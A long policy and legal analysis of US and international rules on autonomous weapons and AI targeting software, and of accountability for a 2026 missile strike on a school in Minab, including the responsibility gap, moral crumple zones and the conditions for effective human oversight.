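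The directive requires that trained operators have an interface they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment, and make sure commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions. Everyone who authorises or operates the weapon must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

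### The senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that tests were realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A change to the algorithms, targets or place of use requires another review if it takes the weapon outside what the officials approved.

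Some weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A missile fired on by a Phalanx gun clearly qualifies. A crewed aircraft, like those shot down in the Patriot accidents of 2003, presumably counts as equipment too, despite the people inside. The exemptions therefore make most sense against missiles and drones. Commanders need senior approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the listed exemptions.

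The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be designed to allow for human judgment, and the services must still have its legality reviewed separately. But the waiver bypasses the officials best placed to refuse a weapon that its sponsors want quickly, at a time when those sponsors are most likely to take shortcuts.

The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it made a vague process usable without imposing major new limits. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the process to specific weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether or how often the officials have refused one. The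 Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision requiring the defence secretary to notify congressional committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. The provision allows a classified annex, so Congress might learn of a waiver that the public doesn't know about.

### Software that only recommends a target

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. The Maven Smart System suggests and ranks targets but doesn't fire at them, so on a plain reading the directive doesn't cover it. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as finding possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking the selected ones, so the directive could cover the same ranking software when it is part of a drone system but not when it is used in a headquarters.

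The directive also addresses a different kind of mistake from the one in Minab. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. The missiles in Minab hit the building that officers had chosen. A better interface or a stop button would not have revealed that the building was a school. Other requirements, including the legal review and the commander's approval, did apply to the strike, but they set no standard for the software.

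CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues for a wider definition of autonomous weapons, in which whether a system can "select and engage" targets depends on what it does, not what it is made of. Software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones and decides when they strike would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, even if each drone only follows orders. This is a sensible reading, because a developer could otherwise avoid review by moving the decision from the drone to a server.

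However, it would not cover most targeting software in use today, because their definition still requires the system to act without further intervention by a human operator. If an officer approves each of Maven's recommendations, that counts as intervention, even if each approval takes only a few seconds. The definition would cover Maven only if the military removed that officer.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to broaden the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The rules would then apply to software whose recommendations a person formally accepts or rejects. Most of the evidence on automation bias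 concerns software of this kind.

### The presidential order of June 2026

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it, but outsiders can examine only the 2023 text.

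The memorandum does not require a person to approve an attack. It requires agencies to adopt AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That describes a human on the loop at most, and with a fast weapon the correction may come after the damage. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations it lists there concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Liability for an attack that goes wrong is a separate legal question.

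Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations, and whether anyone had analysed the risks well enough given the short deadline. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for only a modest update to the present definitions, while acknowledging that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

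### What the Senate committee would add

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law. A future defence secretary could not then drop them by issuing a new directive.

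The draft also defines the phrase in more detail. People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must send its controllers adequate data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. Those records could show how often supervisors step in and whether they were right to do so.

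The list goes further than the 2023 directive but still doesn't require approval of each attack. Its requirements could be hard to meet when a drone loses its link, since nobody can then intervene. Designers might comply by making the drone abandon its attack when the link fails, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming the link. The draft completely prohibits the use of AI or autonomy only for decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

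The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would also have a testing office check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House and Senate committees have approved drafts that differ on this subject. Before a bill becomes law, the two chambers must agree on one text and the president must sign it. Until then, the limits on autonomous weapons come mostly from Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

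### The dispute with Anthropic

For a while, a supplier's contract contained one of the stricter limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had decided that AI companies must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon responded by taking what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

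Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" can include them. Anthropic's condition was therefore stricter than government policy, but it applied only to Anthropic's models. It also did not stop the military from using Claude to help officers choose targets that they then approved.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government should set the rules for its armed forces, and that a commander who depends on a program in combat can't have the supplier switch it off. NSPM-11 makes the second point explicit policy. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how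 the government uses their products. But removing a supplier's limits makes the public rules more important, and those rules don't define the level of human judgment they require.

### Commitments outside the United States

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader than the directive because it covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia, and it isn't legally binding. Under the declaration, endorsing states should train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias.

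That provision addresses the right problem, since an officer accepting a bad recommendation is more common than a weapon with no supervisor. However, it calls for training but sets no test of whether the training works. The West Point experiment gives some reason for caution, because it couldn't show that education explained the cadets' advantage.

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Supervising the weapon in real time can meet this requirement, as can setting its limits beforehand. In practice, the British position is close to the American one. Ministers can revise the policy without a vote in Parliament.

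China's stated position is less strict than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five basic characteristics of such weapons, including the absence of human control throughout the mission, the lack of any way to stop the weapon once it has started, and the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that. China would allow other autonomous weapons if people could suspend them at any time. That condition could be demanding if China applied it to drones that lose contact with their operators, but the position paper doesn't oblige the Chinese military to do so.

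### The UN text of September 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September, the treaty's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for defining and using lethal autonomous weapons, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). An expert group had worked on these elements for three years.

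Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the text in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The text confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons. People must exercise enough control and judgment to ensure that the weapons' use complies with that law, and must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. The text also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to preserve responsibility.

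The agreement required concessions. Austria's delegate told the meeting that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down". According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for trying to weaken the report.

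Support for a treaty has grown. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft when a session opened in March, and over 70 did by the end of that week. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 of the convention's 128 members among them. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. Lex International, a group that funds policy work, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

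The expert group recommended that the convention's review conference in November 2026 endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Neither decision could create binding rules by December. The text would remain non-binding even if endorsed, and a mandate to negotiate would only start work on a new protocol, which would bind the states that later joined it. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, argues for acting before the weapons are widespread and points to the convention's successful ban on blinding lasers. That ban is an encouraging precedent for acting early, but armies gave up much less by renouncing blinding lasers than they would by renouncing drones that work under jamming.

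| Standard | Whom it binds | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | The US Defense Department | Exercise appropriate judgment, understand the weapon, and switch its functions on and off |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | Supervise, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a political commitment | Understand the system's limits and guard against automation bias |
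| UN expert text, September 2026 | Nobody | Understand likely effects, and exercise enough control and judgment to comply with the law of war |
| British policy, 2022 | The Ministry of Defence, as policy | Supervise the weapon or set its limits beforehand, depending on context |
| Chinese position paper, 2022 | Nobody | Suspend a permitted weapon at any time |

### Control or judgment?

Many of the states and campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised from 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters usually mean that a person understands the weapon and the setting, can foresee what the weapon will attack, and can either intervene or keep it within tight limits of time and place. They added "meaningful" to exclude a person who presses a button without knowing what will follow.

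The United States prefers "judgment" because "control" can suggest that someone must steer or watch a weapon until it hits. Armies have used homing missiles for decades without that kind of control. The US government also argued in its 2018 paper that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations may control every part of it and still exercise almost no judgment. Critics can fairly reply that the US standard of "appropriate" judgment is so flexible that almost any arrangement might qualify.

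Drafts of the UN text used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes an early 2026 meeting where one delegation wanted to prohibit any weapon that allowed for neither this nor meaningful human control. States that accept the word "control" may still disagree about what it requires. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that each state should decide what form it takes. It also said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

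The choice between "judgment" and "control" would matter in practice if a treaty attached specific duties to each word. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and attack armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres for an hour, and jamming cuts its link after ten minutes. A judgment standard would let the drone continue for the other 50 minutes if the commander had allowed for a lost link when choosing the area and time. A control standard that required someone to be able to intervene throughout would make it break off. The army would then have to abandon many missions in heavily jammed areas, but the drone would not attack a civilian lorry that it mistook for an armoured vehicle after the link failed.

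With targeting software, judgment can be a harder standard to meet than control. Israeli officers reportedly approved names from Lavender after 20 seconds. Officers who do this can refuse and so have control over the strike, but it is much more doubtful that they exercise any judgment. A rule that addressed the American argument about reflexive approval would have to cover how long officers look, what evidence they examine, and how often officers in that post refuse. Directive 3000.09 covers none of this for software that only recommends targets.

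## Who answers for a mistake made by people and machines together?

States have to make amends when their forces break the law of war, even if no individual is guilty. Holding a particular person responsible is harder. Investigators can name the officer who approved a machine's recommendation, but that officer may be unable to explain the recommendation and may have had little chance of spotting the error. Several legal analyses of the Minab strike conclude that US forces failed to check the target properly. They differ on whether anyone committed a crime, which depends largely on what the people who approved the target knew.

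### Four kinds of accountability

People who call for accountability after a wrongful strike may want an explanation of who decided what, and on what evidence. They may want the armed forces to discipline whoever was at fault, or a court to convict them. They may want the state to apologise and compensate the victims, or to fix what went wrong so that it doesn't happen again. The United States has often done some of these things without the others.

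| Attack | Explanation | Punishment | Amends | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Public inquiry report within two months | None | $61.8 million to victims' families in 1996, with no admission of liability | Navy research on decisions under stress |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | An account to China, which rejected it | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | $4.5 million for the dead and injured, $28 million for the building | Changes to the upkeep of target and no-strike databases |
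| Ten civilians in Kabul, 2021 | Within a month | None | An offer of payments | A civilian-harm programme, which ended in 2025 |
| Minab school, 2026 | Inquiry still unpublished in early December | None made public | None made public | None made public |

The families of those killed on Flight 655 received money more than seven years after an inquiry cleared the crew. Belgrade is the only one of the four cases in which anyone is known to have lost a job. Yet 27 years later, American missiles hit a school because of another outdated record. Punishing the people who handled one bad record evidently didn't fix how the government keeps such records.

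Having a person approve each strike mainly helps with punishment, because the log shows who approved it. It helps less with explanation, because an officer can describe what was on the screen but usually not why the software ranked one building above another. The state's duty to make amends doesn't depend on whether anyone approved the strike. Correcting what went wrong may depend on people who never saw the target, such as those who maintain a database.

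Demands for accountability over Minab differ in the same way. The July letter from Senator Schiff's office asked only for explanation and correction, including a version of the inquiry that can be made public. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further, calling for full compensation and for independent investigations that hold those responsible to account, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* asks investigators to establish how the military may have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. That explanation would be the most useful for judging human-machine teaming, but an inquiry that looked only for a culprit could easily omit it.

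### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers, including Andreas Matthias in "The responsibility gap" (2004), argue that there may be no one to blame when certain machines make mistakes.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Some machines learn from experience, so their behaviour comes to depend on rules that neither the maker nor the operator wrote.
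3. Neither of them can therefore fully foresee or control what such a machine does.
4. So there will be some harm for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Robert Sparrow, who later warned with Adam Henschke of "minotaur" teams, applied this to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He then imagined an autonomous weapon committing an atrocity and considered who could answer for it. The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they are less responsible for its choices the more freely it makes them. The commander who launched it did not pick the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who can kill but can't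 bear full responsibility for it.

Human-machine teaming restores a person who picks the target, but this closes the responsibility gap only if that person can check the machine's work. The approving officer, too, has to meet the condition in Matthias's first premise. An officer who can't tell when the software is wrong, and has no time to find out, is in nearly the same position as Sparrow's commander.

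The usual reply rejects the first premise, because people often answer for risks they knowingly create, even when they can't foresee the particular result. A gunner doesn't know exactly where each shell will land but is still responsible for firing near a village. Likewise, a general who adopts software with a known error rate can't say which recommendations will be wrong, but knows that some will. On this view, designers answer for how they tested the system and what they disclosed, and buyers answer for accepting the evidence. Those who authorise the system answer for the conditions of use, and commanders answer for the pace and staffing.

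*Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) recommends that armed forces set an "error budget", the number of errors a mission can absorb in a given period. Bellotti, who was an engineer at a defence software company, pointed out that a 90 percent accuracy rate sounds high but means ten mistakes in every 100 cases. She meant the budget as an engineering tool, but it would also help investigators, because somebody would have had to approve the number.

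The reply is convincing about compensation and correction, which don't require anyone to have foreseen the particular mistake, but less so about punishment. A dozen people may each have made a small, defensible contribution to a strike without any of them committing a crime. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI, as the Belgrade bombing shows. Learning software makes the problem worse by adding a contributor that nobody can punish and by giving the others a reason to say they couldn't have foreseen the mistake.

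### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that the wrong person would take the blame. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Air France crash of 2009, in which operators faced confusing machines in an emergency and then took much of the blame.

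A later case fits her description, though not perfectly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that usually worked, which people are known to do badly.

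Bellotti expects automation to make operators less able to defend themselves against blame. Military intelligence analysts told her company that senior analysts develop their judgment by first doing hours of dull labelling and data entry. If software takes over those junior jobs, the next generation of supervisors will be less able to recognise a wrong output, but their names will still be on the approvals. Her company sold software meant to work alongside analysts, so she had a commercial reason to say this, but her account of how people learn the work is plausible.

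Governments can also blame the person closest to a strike for political reasons. In March 2026, Iranian embassies published pictures of the two senior officers of the destroyer USS Spruance and called them criminals, alleging that they had authorised the three Tomahawks that hit the school, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Iran names two US officers over Minab school strike, shares images* (2026). Staff elsewhere reportedly prepared the coordinates from an outdated database entry. Even if the Spruance fired the missiles, its captain would normally have had no reason to investigate what the building was.

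Experiments with imaginary accidents suggest that the public shares some of this tendency. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (2020), asked people about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had erred, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that the public would react too weakly to faults in the cars.

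In "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed it faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk.

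If people judge officers the same way, an officer who approves an ordinary-looking recommendation is safer from blame than one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong. That gives officers a personal reason to defer to the software, on top of automation bias. The results may not carry over to officers, since the participants weren't military judges. The decisions also differ, because a doctor who rejects advice still treats the patient, while an officer who rejects a target usually leaves it alone.

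### An officer with 60 seconds

Suppose an army uses software to find buildings where an enemy stores rockets. The software is right 94 percent of the time, and the developer has told the army so. A commander wants to get through 500 recommendations in a day and gives one officer 60 seconds for each. One recommendation is to strike a warehouse. The officer sees a label, a confidence score and a two-year-old picture, and approves the strike after 45 seconds. The warehouse contains food, and the strike kills nine workers.

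Matthias and Sparrow have a strong case if we consider only the decision about this warehouse. The developer couldn't have foreseen that the software would mislabel it, the commander never saw it, and the officer had little to check the label against.

The case is much weaker when we consider the whole day. About 30 of the 500 recommendations will be wrong. If the officer catches a third of them, 20 strikes will hit the wrong building, and the commander could have worked this out the evening before. If it takes ten minutes to obtain and study a recent picture, doing so for all 500 would take about 83 hours, which seven officers could manage in a 12-hour day. The commander chose to use one officer and no recent pictures, which made about 20 wrong strikes likely. It is fair to hold the commander responsible for that choice.

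An inquiry might never reach the staffing decision, because the log shows the officer's name and the 45 seconds she took but not that decision. Elish's warning therefore applies here, though whether the officer is a scapegoat depends on what she could have done. If a recent picture was one click away, or she was free to put the target on hold, she was careless. If she had held ten targets that morning and the commander had told her to stop holding them, most of the blame belongs to the commander. If the screen warned that the picture was out of date and she understood the danger but approved the strike anyway, she knowingly took a risk, which is much more serious than making a mistake.

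Disciplining the officer would not provide the other three kinds of accountability. The developer might be the only one who could explain why the software classified the warehouse as a rocket store. The state would still owe compensation if the strike broke the law. The next officer would have the same software and the same 60 seconds, so the mistake could happen again.

### What the law asks of an attacker

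Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Orenstein (2026) explains in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, that this provision is widely recognised as binding on all states by custom. What is feasible depends on the time, the resources and the situation, so a platoon under fire can do far less than a staff choosing buildings weeks before a war.

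If an attacker is unsure whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, has a military use, Article 52 requires them to presume it is civilian. An officer who can't tell within 60 seconds should therefore hold the target rather than approve it.

Accepting a machine's label does not verify it. Orenstein says US doctrine requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than simply inherit a database entry. The agency that supplies the data supports this work but doesn't take it over. The officers, lawyers and commander who approve the target share the duty, and Orenstein insists that none of them can delegate it to an algorithm.

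An honest mistake can still break these rules. Orenstein writes that the test is in principle objective, so attacking a civilian building violates the law whatever the attacker believed. The US view accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. A sincere but careless belief does not make the attack lawful under either approach, although it may reduce the attacker's guilt. In practice, the question is usually whether the attacker took reasonable steps to check that the target was lawful.

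Criminal guilt normally requires more than a breach.

| Rule | What must be shown | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take precautions | Attackers didn't do what was feasible to verify the target | The state |
| Dereliction of duty, US military law | A service member knew of a duty, or should have, and neglected it, even through carelessness | That service member |
| War crime of attacking civilian objects, Rome Statute | The attacker intended to hit a civilian object and knew it was one | The attacker |
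| War crime, under the broader view of some courts and lawyers | The attacker knew of a serious risk to civilians and went ahead regardless | The attacker |
| Command responsibility, Rome Statute | A military commander knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them | The commander |

Recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known risk, falls between intent and negligence, and whether it is enough for a war crime is disputed. Orenstein follows the general rule of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. That rule requires intent and knowledge, and Orenstein considers even gross negligence insufficient. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in 2003, when it held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The case was against Stanislav Galić, a general whose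 forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a bad enough failure can be evidence that the attackers didn't care whom they hit.

Command responsibility applies when subordinates commit crimes, not whenever something goes wrong under a commander. If no subordinate had a guilty state of mind, there was generally no crime for the commander to prevent. But a commander who personally approves a bad target is a direct participant and must answer for that decision.

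State responsibility is simpler in principle, because a state answers for what its armed forces do and must make full reparation for unlawful harm. Investigators don't have to work out which of 30 people made the decisive mistake, or whether it began with a person or a program. But state responsibility is hard to enforce, since few courts can order a powerful state to pay without its consent.

### Breach, crime or both?

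Orenstein concluded in March that American officers had failed in their duty to verify the target at Minab. He found it hard to reconcile their duty to do everything feasible with the use of years-old data about a fixed, visibly civilian building. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the group's Washington director, Sarah Yager, says the findings show a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

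But Orenstein did not think the strike was a war crime on the facts then known, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school. He saw dereliction of duty as the most realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

This has two problems. The offence applies only to uniformed service members. If the people who failed to update the record were civilian employees of an intelligence agency, or engineers at a software company, a court-martial normally could not try them. Orenstein also describes the failure as systemic rather than individual, since a legal review based on the same old data could not have found the mistake. If so, prosecutors will struggle to connect it to one person. The easiest person to connect it to may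 be a junior officer responsible for one database entry among thousands, which is the outcome Elish warned about.

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders meet the knowledge requirement for command responsibility if they should have known of the violation, given the circumstances. Orenstein mistakenly applies the test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The correction probably doesn't change his conclusion, since subordinates would still have to have committed a crime.

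On 17 September the UN mission reached a harsher conclusion, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is the standard for a fact-finding body, and it is well below the proof a criminal court needs. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes the mission's caveat that it had neither American replies to its questions nor the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry.

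The mission also used satellite images, videos and analysis of the munitions, and it interviewed 73 people for a report that covered Iran's repression of protesters as well. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) says investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. The mission's finding that US forces aimed at the school itself seems to rule out one defence, that the children died as a side effect of an attack on the naval base.

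"Indiscriminate" is an odd description of the US attack. The word usually refers to attacks that nobody aims at a specific military target, such as unguided rockets fired into a town, whereas US forces aimed accurate missiles at one building. According to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the mission called the attack indiscriminate because of a reckless failure to verify the target. This makes some sense, because someone who bombs a building without finding out what it is hasn't distinguished between soldiers and children. But this reasoning brings a failure to check very close to a war crime, and many lawyers will want clear evidence that the people involved knew how great the risk was.

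Both commentators criticize the report. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The commentator at Opinio Juris calls the report's analysis of war crimes unconvincing, but has no doubt that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the war.

Orenstein and the mission disagree partly about which crime to consider. He asks whether anyone intentionally attacked a civilian object, which is a crime under the Rome Statute. The mission considered the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which the Red Cross lists under customary law but the statute doesn't include as a separate offence. An analysis of the strike in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also took the broader view, arguing that people who acted "sufficiently recklessly" may be guilty of a war crime. Amnesty International (2026) likewise described circumstances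 in which the strike would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack and said investigators must then treat it as a war crime.

Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) published their examination of the evidence in two parts in November. The first, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, asks whether the strike broke the law of war. The second, Just Security's *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), followed a day later. A strike can be unlawful without being a crime, but much of the public argument assumes that a strike was either a crime or an innocent accident, so it makes sense to ask whether the strike was unlawful separately from whether anyone committed a crime.

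American officials have stressed the school's location. Admiral Cooper told Congress that the case was more complex than the average strike because the school stood on "an active IRGC cruise missile base", according to Space War. Lawfire's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) agrees that it is complex and calls for a thorough and independent investigation. The blog's introduction to Boothby's guest post, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), adds that the location raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a military site.

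That is a fair criticism of Iran, because states must keep civilians away from military targets where they can. But one side's failure doesn't release the other from its duties. The school's location is also an awkward defence. If planners didn't know about the school, its location may help explain their confusion, but not their failure to check. If they did know, they could not claim an honest mistake about what the building was.

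### What would settle the disagreement

The most important missing fact is what the people who approved the strike knew. Orenstein wrote in March, four months before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Those warnings weaken the claim of an honest mistake, but how much depends on how specific they were. A general notice that much of the target list was old would be evidence of carelessness, or of recklessness if commanders understood that some entries were probably wrong. A warning about this particular building would be much more serious. If anyone who approved the strike had read the analyst's 2019 note about changes to the building, the case could become one of knowledge rather than recklessness.

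A legal test that depends on knowledge unfortunately favours officers who never open a recent picture, because they can truthfully say they didn't know. Officers who look and notice something wrong have the knowledge the test requires. The only person publicly known to have noticed the changes at Minab is the analyst who reported them. A charge such as dereliction of duty partly corrects for this, since failing to look can itself be the offence.

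The time between the missiles also matters. Orenstein describes three hits and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned parents. He asks whether anyone assessed the first hit before the later missiles struck. The UN mission found that the school was hit twice, a short time apart. A teacher put the interval at less than a minute. If that is right, hardly anyone could have seen the result and called off the second missile. If the interval was several minutes, investigators should ask who was watching and whether they could still have redirected or stopped the missile.

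Investigators also need to know what the software did. Orenstein suggests that if Maven took in the old database labels with no step to verify them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence", though it did not create it. That could make an individual officer's mistake more understandable, but it would also increase the responsibility of whoever put the system into use without such a step. If the screen showed the officer a clear warning, the software would not excuse the mistake.

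Outsiders can't obtain most of these facts without the Pentagon's help. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is poorly suited to giving the quick clarity the public wants after an attack kills civilians. One reason is that it judges attackers largely by the information they had, and they control that information. An armed force can therefore prolong the uncertainty by withholding its own inquiry, then point to that uncertainty when others accuse it of a crime. Orenstein argues that states are legally obliged to investigate credible allegations like these and to publish the investigation.

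Compensation could come sooner, because nobody would have to identify a guilty officer or work out what Maven contributed. If the United States maintains that the mistake was reasonable, it may deny that it owes anything, but it can still pay, as it paid the families of Flight 655's Iranian victims without admitting liability.

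## What makes human oversight work?

A human check on a machine works when the person has information the machine lacks, enough time to use it, the skill to judge it, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. Experiments support several ways to create these conditions, although most participants were doctors, pilots or volunteers rather than soldiers. After the Minab strike, US Central Command (CENTCOM) added machine checks to its targeting. These checks will help most when they use sources other than the military's own database. Two proposals from 2026 would change the person's role. One would treat people as "handlers" of AI systems, like soldiers who work with dogs, which seems impractical for software with 100,000 users. The other would have commanders set limits in advance, which suits a fast campaign better, although a machine that applies those limits to bad data will still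 hit the wrong building.

### Five conditions

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. Overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They also need time, resources, motivation and clear responsibilities. Badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

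An officer who approves targets needs information, time, skill, authority and freedom from penalty, all at once. If each condition holds 80 percent of the time and they fail independently, all five hold in only 33 percent of cases (0.8 to the fifth power). More of one can't make up for the absence of another. An officer with an hour per target will still miss an error in the database entry if there is no other source to check it against.

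Before the Minab strike, different people met different conditions for effective oversight. The analyst who noticed the school had the information and skill. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings had the authority to put the target on hold, but apparently not the analyst's information.

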